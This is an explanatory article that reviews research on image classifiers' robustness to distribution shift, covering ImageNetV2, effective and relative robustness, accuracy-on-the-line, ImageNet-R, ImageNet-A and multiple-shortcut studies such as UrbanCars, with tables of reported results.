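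### How people did on the same pictures

The correction explains how harder pictures got into ImageNetV2. Comparing classifiers with people can help show whether a good classifier should also find those pictures harder. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five members of their team to tell the 1,000 classes apart, including the dog breeds. The five then labelled 1,000 pictures from each test set, shuffled together.

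Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring to accept any correct label. ImageNet accepts only one label per picture, even when a photograph of a desk also shows a laptop and a mug. The change mattered for the 18.2% of ImageNet pictures that had more than one correct label.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| Network pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |
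| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 points |
| Labeller E, the most accurate on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 points |

None of the five people lost as much as one percentage point of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while all the models lost between 5 and 8. Labeller D was about as accurate as the Instagram network on ImageNet but five points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

The five people tested all co-wrote the paper, so they are a small and unusual sample, and three of them had reviewed labels for the test pictures several months earlier. Each score also has a margin of error of one or two percentage points. But the two who had never seen the pictures kept their accuracy just as well.

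I think both results can be true. Crowd workers agreed less about the ImageNetV2 pictures, and this lower agreement accounts for most of the models' drop in accuracy. Trained people could still name the objects, so the pictures weren't impossible or mislabelled. The models were sensitive to something that careful people can handle.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* offers a further explanation. 

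That 2024 study attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNetV2's larger share of images with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since the models' accuracy fell less when any correct label counted, but it still fell by 5 to 8 points.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two newer models had overtaken the best of the five labellers on ImageNet as a whole, though people were still slightly better on the object classes. The comparison used only the original ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't show how the newer models would have done against people on ImageNetV2.

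### Effective and relative robustness

Whatever caused the drop, a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A method that raises a model's ImageNetV2 score may therefore have improved its general accuracy without making it more robust. To account for this, Taori and colleagues take the model's ImageNetV2 score and subtract the score expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

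They take models trained without any robustness method and fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. Write acc₁ for a model's in-distribution accuracy, acc₂ for its shifted accuracy, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts when acc₁ is x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line has a ρ of zero. Taori and colleagues fit the line on a logit scale, where an accuracy a becomes ln(a / (1 − a)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%.

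Their invented pair of models shows how the measure works. Model A fell from 80% to 75%, and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose, again as an invention, that the fit for ordinary models is

logit β(x) = 0.8 × logit(x) − 0.31.

For model A, logit(0.80) is 1.386, so the formula gives 0.799, an accuracy of 69.0%. For model B, logit(0.90) is 2.197, so the formula gives 1.448, an accuracy of 81.0%.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | ρ |
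|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 69.0% | 75% | +6.0 points |
| Model B | 90% | 81.0% | 76% | −5.0 points |

The plain gap can mislead. Under the same fit, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy would lose 11 points and one with 90% would lose 9, even though both have a ρ of zero.

A high ρ doesn't make a method worth using, because a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a robustness method to a model f and gets a new model f′:

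τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If a developer had applied a method to model B and produced model A, ρ would have risen by 11 points. But τ would be 75 − 76 = −1 point, so the developer would have been better off keeping B. A useful method needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

Researchers still control for accuracy in a similar way. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a language model that improves on one shifted test also improves on another. Better models tend to score higher on every test, so scores on any two tests would seem to be correlated. The study therefore removes the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts, then measures the correlation between what is left.

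### 204 models on seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these models, 78 had ordinary training on ImageNet, 30 had substantially more training data, and most of the rest used a robustness method, such as data augmentation or training on adversarial examples.

The test conditions include seven natural shifts:

- Four are newly collected datasets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes), and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
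- Two test consistency, using the same video collections. Neighbouring frames look much alike to people, but a model may label them differently. A model gets credit only if it is right on the worst frame in the neighbourhood.
- The last is ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

On the four new datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. The r² of the linear fit, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

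Most robustness methods left models close to the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had extra training data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, and Noisy Student had 1.1. These gains are small. On ImageNetV2, Noisy Student lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the line predicted.

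Extra data didn't always help. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images used for Noisy Student had a ρ of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's training images, and others on fewer classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter, but their own experiments used only subsets of ImageNet, so they could not test the effect of larger datasets.

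The video tests show why researchers need both measures. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust consistency test, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, meaning their answers changed less from frame to frame than those of ordinary models with the same single-frame accuracy. But adversarial training had made them less accurate to begin with, and the average τ for the ResNet-50s was −8.5 points. A researcher who looked only at ρ would recommend a method that made the models worse on the test, while one who looked only at τ would miss the steadier predictions, which might be valuable if developers could get them without losing accuracy. Noisy Student came closer to combining the two, with high accuracy and a ρ of 2.4 points.

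The baseline also has to account for how a test set's images were chosen. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The trend changes there because a ResNet-50 was used to choose the images, so Taori and colleagues had to fit a separate line on each side of that level. With a single line, they could have mistaken an effect of the selection for robustness.

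They concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best, which other researchers dispute.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is meaningful only where ordinary models follow a clear trend. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how common such trends are in *Accuracy on the Line*, with more than 3,000 trained models. They included old methods, such as comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours in the training set, as well as neural networks. These are some of their fits:

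| Training data | Shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

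On several of these shifts, training a model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's size moved it along the line rather than off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes kept models on the same line and sometimes produced a different one. Effective robustness is therefore harder to compare between models with different training data.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty t and each model a skill s. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the set is

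Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on the probit scale, which resembles the logit scale. On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so plotting the two accuracies against each other also gives a straight line. Suppose a harder test set lowers every model's probit score by 0.3. Of two models that differ only in skill, one with 50% accuracy falls to 38.2%, a loss of 11.8 points, while one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, a loss of 8.3 points.

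Miller and colleagues give a mathematical account that also suggests when the line should break. Two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres, μ and −μ, in a space of d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift moves the centre μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread of the points by g. They prove that, with high probability,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (a/g) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

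with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that the classifier chose without knowing it. The random part of the shift therefore hardly affects the classifier, and what remains affects all classifiers in the same regular way.

The result depends on the shift being independent of the classifier. This assumption fails if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses Δ to hurt it, and may also fail if pretraining data contains hints about Δ. The proof also assumes that the shift doesn't change the shape of the clouds. Ordinary Gaussian noise breaks this assumption for real images, because it adds equal variation in every direction while the images vary much more in some directions than others. To test this, Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images,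 and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Where better models do worse

In their study, the line failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter. The in-distribution score is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital, and there is no sensible baseline for computing ρ.

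Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even have lower accuracy under distribution shift, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report for several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, a developer has to give up some in-distribution accuracy to get the best accuracy after the shift.

Many studies train several versions of a model and keep only the one with the best in-distribution accuracy. When in-distribution accuracy is inversely related to accuracy on the shifted data, this procedure discards the versions that would have done best on the shifted data. A study that finds only positive trends may therefore have discarded the versions that would have shown an inverse one.

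In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. For example, if some training images have wrong labels, a model can fit those labels only by using accidental details of the images. This may do little harm on similar data, but the details can mislead the model once a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data under such conditions. The conditions seem plausible because real datasets often contain both noise and nuisance features, but a proof about linear classifiers can't show how often large networks meet them.

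### Can a benchmark on the line detect shortcuts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use these exceptions to criticise the benchmarks. They start from spurious correlations, patterns that help a model on its training data but don't hold elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by grass and camels by sand (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*). A model that relies on such patterns should lose accuracy after a shift. Yet on many popular benchmarks, ordinary training gives the best shifted accuracy, and higher in-distribution accuracy goes with higher shifted accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

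In a made-up example, one model identifies an animal from the background and another from its shape. The shape model is right 85% of the time on any background.

| Pictures where the background suits the animal | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (in-distribution) | 90% | 85% |
| 88% (mild shift) | 88% | 85% |
| 10% (reversed) | 10% | 85% |

The background model still scores higher under the mild shift, so a benchmark with that shift would favour the shortcut. The shape model scores higher only when the background suits the animal in fewer than 85% of the pictures.

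Experiments with known shortcuts show the same pattern. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, colour is correlated with the label in the training data, and the designer can reverse the correlation in the test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy when the correlation held and did badly when it was reversed. Adding training data with a weaker correlation didn't solve the problem, but adding data with a reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one.

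A medical test had the opposite fault. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) held out hospital data from the southern United States to test robustness to shift. Ordinary training did as well there as the reference models used to show what was achievable, so the region probably posed no shift. Methods that forced a model to ignore differences between hospitals could lower its accuracy, so ranking robustness methods by this test would have penalised them for addressing a problem that the test didn't contain.

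But a benchmark may still be able to reveal shortcuts when the models tested on it fall on a line. Suppose that every model classifies 30% of pictures by their background and the rest by shape, and that the models differ only in how well they recognise shapes. If the background indicates the correct label in 90% of the original pictures but only 10% of the new ones, every model loses 24 percentage points of accuracy. The models lie on a perfect line, yet a model that ignored the background would be far above it. The criticism is therefore strongest when the models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut, and models with similar training on the same data may not differ much.

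ImageNetV2 is also evidence against dismissing a benchmark just because models' accuracy on it rises in a straight line with their accuracy on the original test. Its linear fit is almost perfect, yet Shankar and colleagues' human labellers lost far less accuracy than models that started from the same level. The test can therefore detect a kind of robustness that people have and those models lacked. It may not show whether a model avoids shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues collected its pictures to resemble ImageNet's as closely as possible and had no reason to break the usual links between objects and backgrounds.

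A line for a whole test set can also hide failures within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The groups they found sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set. Any such search will pick out some images by chance, so the result is more convincing if the trend also holds for models not used in the search. The researchers do report that the images in a group share meaningful features, which would be unlikely by chance alone. If they are right, some existing benchmarks do contain harmful shifts that the average score conceals.

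Benchmarks with known shortcuts don't settle which methods are robust, either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared several such benchmarks and found that the best methods on one could do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

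## ImageNet-R and the case for testing on several shifts

The best method can depend on which natural shift is tested, just as it can depend on which shortcut benchmark is used. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four kinds of remedy (larger models, self-attention, data augmentation and pretraining) on new datasets and found that none helped on every one. They also used their results to dispute what Taori and colleagues had reported, that robustness to synthetic shifts mostly fails to carry over to natural ones.

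### Four datasets

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (the "R" in its name) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and tattoos. The team searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed the object. Graduate students then removed pictures with wrong labels or more than one label. The team used only 200 classes partly because some objects rarely appear in art, and partly to avoid near-identical classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which few people could tell apart in a cartoon.

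Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. It is a natural counterpart to the simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

The other two datasets come with their own training images. StreetView StoreFronts contains shop fronts cropped from Google's street photographs, and the model has to identify which of 20 types of business each one is, such as a bakery or pharmacy. All 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada or Mexico, date from 2019 and were taken with a new camera system. Each of the four shifted test sets changes one of these conditions. Two use images from earlier years (2017 and 2018), one uses images from an older camera, and one uses images from France.

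DeepFashion Remixed works similarly with photographs of clothes. Each of its eight shifted test sets changes the garment's apparent size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. A picture can show several garments, and the model should name them all.

Hendrycks and colleagues changed one attribute at a time because earlier natural test sets had changed several at once. If new photographs come from a different country, year and camera, a drop in accuracy could be due to any of the three. By holding the year and camera fixed, they could attribute a drop to the country. But "France" still covers many visual differences, including architecture, shop-front design and presumably the language of the signs, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

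### How DeepAugment works

The same paper introduced DeepAugment, a form of data augmentation that distorts pictures by running them through a damaged neural network. It works as follows:

1. Take a network that turns one picture into another. The team used one built for compressing images and one for increasing their resolution.
2. Damage the network at random, for example by setting some of its parameters to zero or reversing their signs.
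3. Run a training picture through the network, and also distort the signals passing between its layers.
4. Keep the output with the original label, and train the classifier on both the distorted and the clean pictures.

A damaged network distorts an image in ways that depend on its content and that nobody specified in advance, whereas AugMix uses fixed operations. The object usually remains recognisable.

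The networks don't need to have learned anything about images. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues used small networks with random parameters and no training. Each block of such a network turns its input x into

x + ε × f(x),

where f is a random transformation and ε, drawn between 0.375 and 0.75, sets its strength. A ResNet-50 trained with Noise2Net misclassified 57.6% of ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8% for one trained with the two original networks. Using all three sources of distortion lowered the error to 56.0%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of the distortions.

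### Errors on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared errors on the renditions with errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Except for the last row, every model is a ResNet-50:

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 points |
| Self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 points |
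| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 points |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 points |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 points |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 points |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 points |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 points |

Adversarial training has the smallest gap but the highest error, so whether it looks best or worst depends on the measure. DeepAugment with AugMix does well on both measures. It cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points, though the model still got more than half of them wrong. The error on photographs barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from greater accuracy in general.

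These results fit an earlier hypothesis that image classifiers rely too much on texture. A plush tiger or a line drawing of a tiger has the animal's shape but not its fur. Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all disturb texture, and each lowered the error by 5 to 6 points. Speckle noise, a simpler alteration, lowered it by only 1.8 points. But ResNet-152 lowered it by 5.2 points with no special augmentation, so disturbing texture in the training images isn't the only way to improve.

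### Pretraining on Instagram

The two pretraining datasets gave very different results. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, only lowered a ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered the error of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 24.2%. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered that network's error only to 47.9%.

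Hendrycks and colleagues discounted the Instagram result. They had no reason to think that the makers of the training set had removed Instagram's many drawings and cartoons, and without access to the images they couldn't tell whether the test was a distribution shift for this network. They gave more weight to ImageNet-21K, which they considered a better-controlled comparison, and concluded that pretraining hardly helped.

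Their doubt is reasonable, but the comparison with ImageNet-21K doesn't settle the matter. The Instagram data had about 70 times as many pictures and a different mix of them, so either difference could explain the larger gain. Instagram pretraining also helped on tests without renditions. It lowered the ResNeXt-101's mCE on ImageNet-C from 66.7 to 51.7 and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, from 10.2% to 45.4%. Renditions in the training data probably explain part of the gain on ImageNet-R, but they can't explain these other gains. To measure how much the renditions contributed, somebody would have to remove them from the Instagram data and pretrain the network again.

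### Shop fronts in France

On the shop fronts, the year and the camera hardly mattered, but the country did. These are the errors of Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50s:

| Training | Same conditions | France | Old camera | 2018 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
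| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 30.2% |

The error roughly doubled in France regardless of the augmentation. AugMix lowered the error there the most, by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment, the best single augmentation on ImageNet-R, raised it by 2.4 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two explanations. Augmentation may mainly correct models' reliance on texture, which helps little when the buildings themselves differ. Or the existing augmentations may not be varied enough to imitate such a change, since adding noise to a photo of an American pharmacy doesn't make it look like a French one.

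They tested only augmentations on this dataset because they could keep each version for just 30 days. So the result can't show whether pretraining or a larger model would have helped in France.

### Which remedy helped where

The paper's summary table marks each combination with a plus if there was evidence that the method helped, and with a minus if there was no such evidence or there was evidence against it. The version below adds an example of each method's score. The first three columns give errors, so lower is better. The DeepFashion Remixed column gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for tasks with several labels per picture, averaged over the eight shifted test sets, so higher is better.

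| Method | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 76.7 | 58.7% | 63.9% | 55.1 |
| Larger models | + (69.3) | + (54.3%) | + (58.7%) | − (57.1) |
| Self-attention | + (70.0) | + (56.5%) | − (63.2%) | − (55.3) |
| Diverse data augmentation (AugMix) | + (65.3) | + (54.4%) | + (58.9%) | − (57.3) |
| Pretraining (ImageNet-21K) | + (65.8) | + (54.8%) | − (62.8%) | − (58.3) |

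On ImageNet-C, all four methods lowered the mCE by much more than their small gains on clean images would suggest. All four also lowered the error on real blur. The evidence for self-attention is the weakest, because it gained 2.2 points on a test set of only 1,000 pictures. The standard deviation of an accuracy score on a set that size is about 1.6 points from the random choice of pictures alone.

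On ImageNet-R, larger models and augmentation reduced both the error and the gap. Self-attention gets a minus because it lowered the error by only 0.7 points and slightly widened the gap. Pretraining also gets a minus, because ImageNet-21K lowered the error by only 1.1 points and the team set the Instagram result aside. If the team had counted it, pretraining would have the strongest plus in the column.

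The minuses for DeepFashion Remixed differ from the others in that most of the methods did improve the shifted score, but only about as much as they improved the score under the original conditions. Pretraining raised both scores by 3.2 points, which left the gap unchanged, but a developer who wanted the best clothes classifier should still use it. Augmentations aimed at a specific shift did little better. Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training pictures to imitate hidden clothing, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which has nothing to do with hidden objects, raised it to 43.2.

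### Do gains on synthetic shifts carry over?

Taori and colleagues had tested whether robustness to image corruptions is related to robustness to natural shifts. For models with a robustness method or extra training data, they computed effective robustness under both kinds of shift and measured the correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For average accuracy on corrupted images, the correlation was about 0.25 with ImageNetV2, 0.06 with ObjectNet and 0.02 with ImageNet-A.

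Their correlations for video frames were higher, at 0.60 for frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.50 for those from YTBB-Robust. Blur was among the corruptions that best predicted robustness on these frames, perhaps because video frames are often blurry. But training on a corruption that predicts robustness may not produce it. Robustness to Gaussian blur and to brightness changes correlated with robustness on several new datasets, but models trained on either corruption had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

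Hendrycks and colleagues replied with two pieces of evidence. On ImageNet-R, whose pictures nobody had altered for the test, augmentation cut the error by more than 10 points. And on blurry photographs, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet-C's simulated blur:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
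| Ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

ImageNet-C's simulated blur was a fair guide to which method handled real blur best, but it overstated how much that method helped. DeepAugment with AugMix improved on ordinary training by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. Pretraining improved on it by 6 points on simulated blur and 3.9 on real blur, so it kept a larger share of its gain than the augmentations did. This would make sense if the augmentations resemble the simulated corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues found for other corruptions.

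Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection. They confirmed the main finding on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNeXt-101 an effective robustness of 11.2 points and a ResNet-50 10.2 points. But the same models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Models with extra training data did best on ImageNet-R, with up to 29.1 points, although those pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on 100 million Flickr pictures had about zero or less. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they warned that the Instagram pictures might contain renditions.

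Their results also show that adversarial training doesn't have to make a model worse on renditions, although the adversarially trained network in the earlier table did worse on them than an ordinary ResNet-50. Another adversarially trained network, which has layers that remove noise from its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial examples, produced the most accurate model on ImageNet-R among those without extra data, at 57.8%, though part of this came from a better backbone.

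Across all the non-standard models, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues left out the adversarially trained models and those with extra data, the correlation rose to 0.76. Corruption scores therefore aren't a reliable way to find the best model for renditions among models of every kind, but they can help in comparing augmentation methods.

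Little factual disagreement remains. Hendrycks and colleagues refuted the claim that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts, a claim they attributed to an earlier version of their opponents' paper. The later version claims only that current methods give little or no consistent improvement, and the shop-front results support this. DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4 but slightly increased the error on shop fronts in France.

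The two teams still disagree about how far to trust ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", while Taori and colleagues say an average over many corruptions is not a comprehensive measure. The second view fits the evidence better. ImageNet-C tracks robustness to real blur and, among augmentation methods, robustness to renditions, but it was not a useful guide to robustness on French shop fronts or ObjectNet. What changes in the picture seems to matter more than whether the change is natural or synthetic. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest prioritizing new methods but testing them on several shifts, including at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

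### ImageNet-A, a test selected against one model

How a test set is selected can also favour some remedies over others. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong. They downloaded labelled pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine, and showed ten crops of each picture to two ResNet-50s. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the right class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they hand-picked clear pictures of a single object.

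The team kept very few pictures. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, the networks misclassified 8,925. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the team chose 80. The full dataset has 7,500 pictures, and the team estimated that their graduate students could classify about 90% of them correctly.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.2% of the pictures correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on ImageNet's own pictures of these classes. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the selection, also got only about 2%. If its errors were unrelated to those of the ResNet-50s, it should have classified about nine in ten correctly, so the two designs must share many weaknesses. Heatmaps and a review of thousands of pictures suggested some of these weaknesses, such as taking snow as a sign of a shovel or a feeder as a sign of a hummingbird.

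The remedies ranked differently here than on ImageNet-R:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| with AugMix | 3.8% |
| with CutMix, the best augmentation tested | 7.3% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-50, a modified design of similar size | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K made little difference. On ImageNet-A, pretraining helped more than any augmentation, and a new architecture helped most. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising way to improve robustness.

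The selection weakens that conclusion. A new design can score higher because it is more robust, but also because it fails on different pictures from the ResNet-50s used for the selection. An augmented ResNet-50 has less of this second advantage. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language, a test of common sense called Swag, whose makers had also filtered out items that existing models could answer. The best model got 59% right when Swag came out, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. ImageNet-A's pictures are hard for transformers too, not only for ResNets. But the first scores on such a test overstate the problem, and a rapid rise afterward can overstate progress.

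### When one remedy makes another problem worse

A single test can miss harm that a remedy causes, as well as the remedy's limits. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied models that had learned two shortcuts at once. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. The background and object both match the car in 90.25% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95), and neither matches in only 0.25%.

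Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the usual mix. Li and colleagues then measured how much accuracy fell when one clue or both pointed the wrong way. They compared ordinary training with Group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the group where the model does worst. It needs labels for the shortcuts, so they tried it with labels for one shortcut and for both:

| Training | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
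|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

When the method was given labels for only one shortcut, it reduced the model's reliance on that shortcut but more than doubled the model's loss from the other. The method would have looked clearly successful on a benchmark that tested only backgrounds.

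Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and classifiers learned to associate it with cartons. Adding a watermark to every validation picture reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with style transfer to make the network rely less on texture. The gap on ImageNet-R shrank from 56.2 to 53.2 points, but a watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which suggests that the network relied more on the watermark.

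This second result is much weaker than the one from UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a difference of six points amounts to three pictures of cartons. Across all 1,000 classes, the loss from the watermark grew by only half a point. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures gives a clearer example. With only its last layer trained on ImageNet, its ImageNet-R gap was 19.8 points, compared with 50.4 for the same design without the extra data. But its loss when backgrounds were mixed up almost doubled, from 5.4 to 10.4 points. Training the whole network on ImageNet reduced that loss to 4.4 points but widened the ImageNet-R gap to 29.6.

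As a remedy, Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation and used another small classifier to set each layer's weight for a given picture. On UrbanCars this cut the drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. However, the developer has to know in advance which kinds of shortcut to counter. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly argues that the usual tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it uses meaningful features instead. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), real data contain several shortcuts, any set of edited training pictures covers only some of them, and the field still lacked a theory of when removing one shortcut makes another worse.

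### Scores since then

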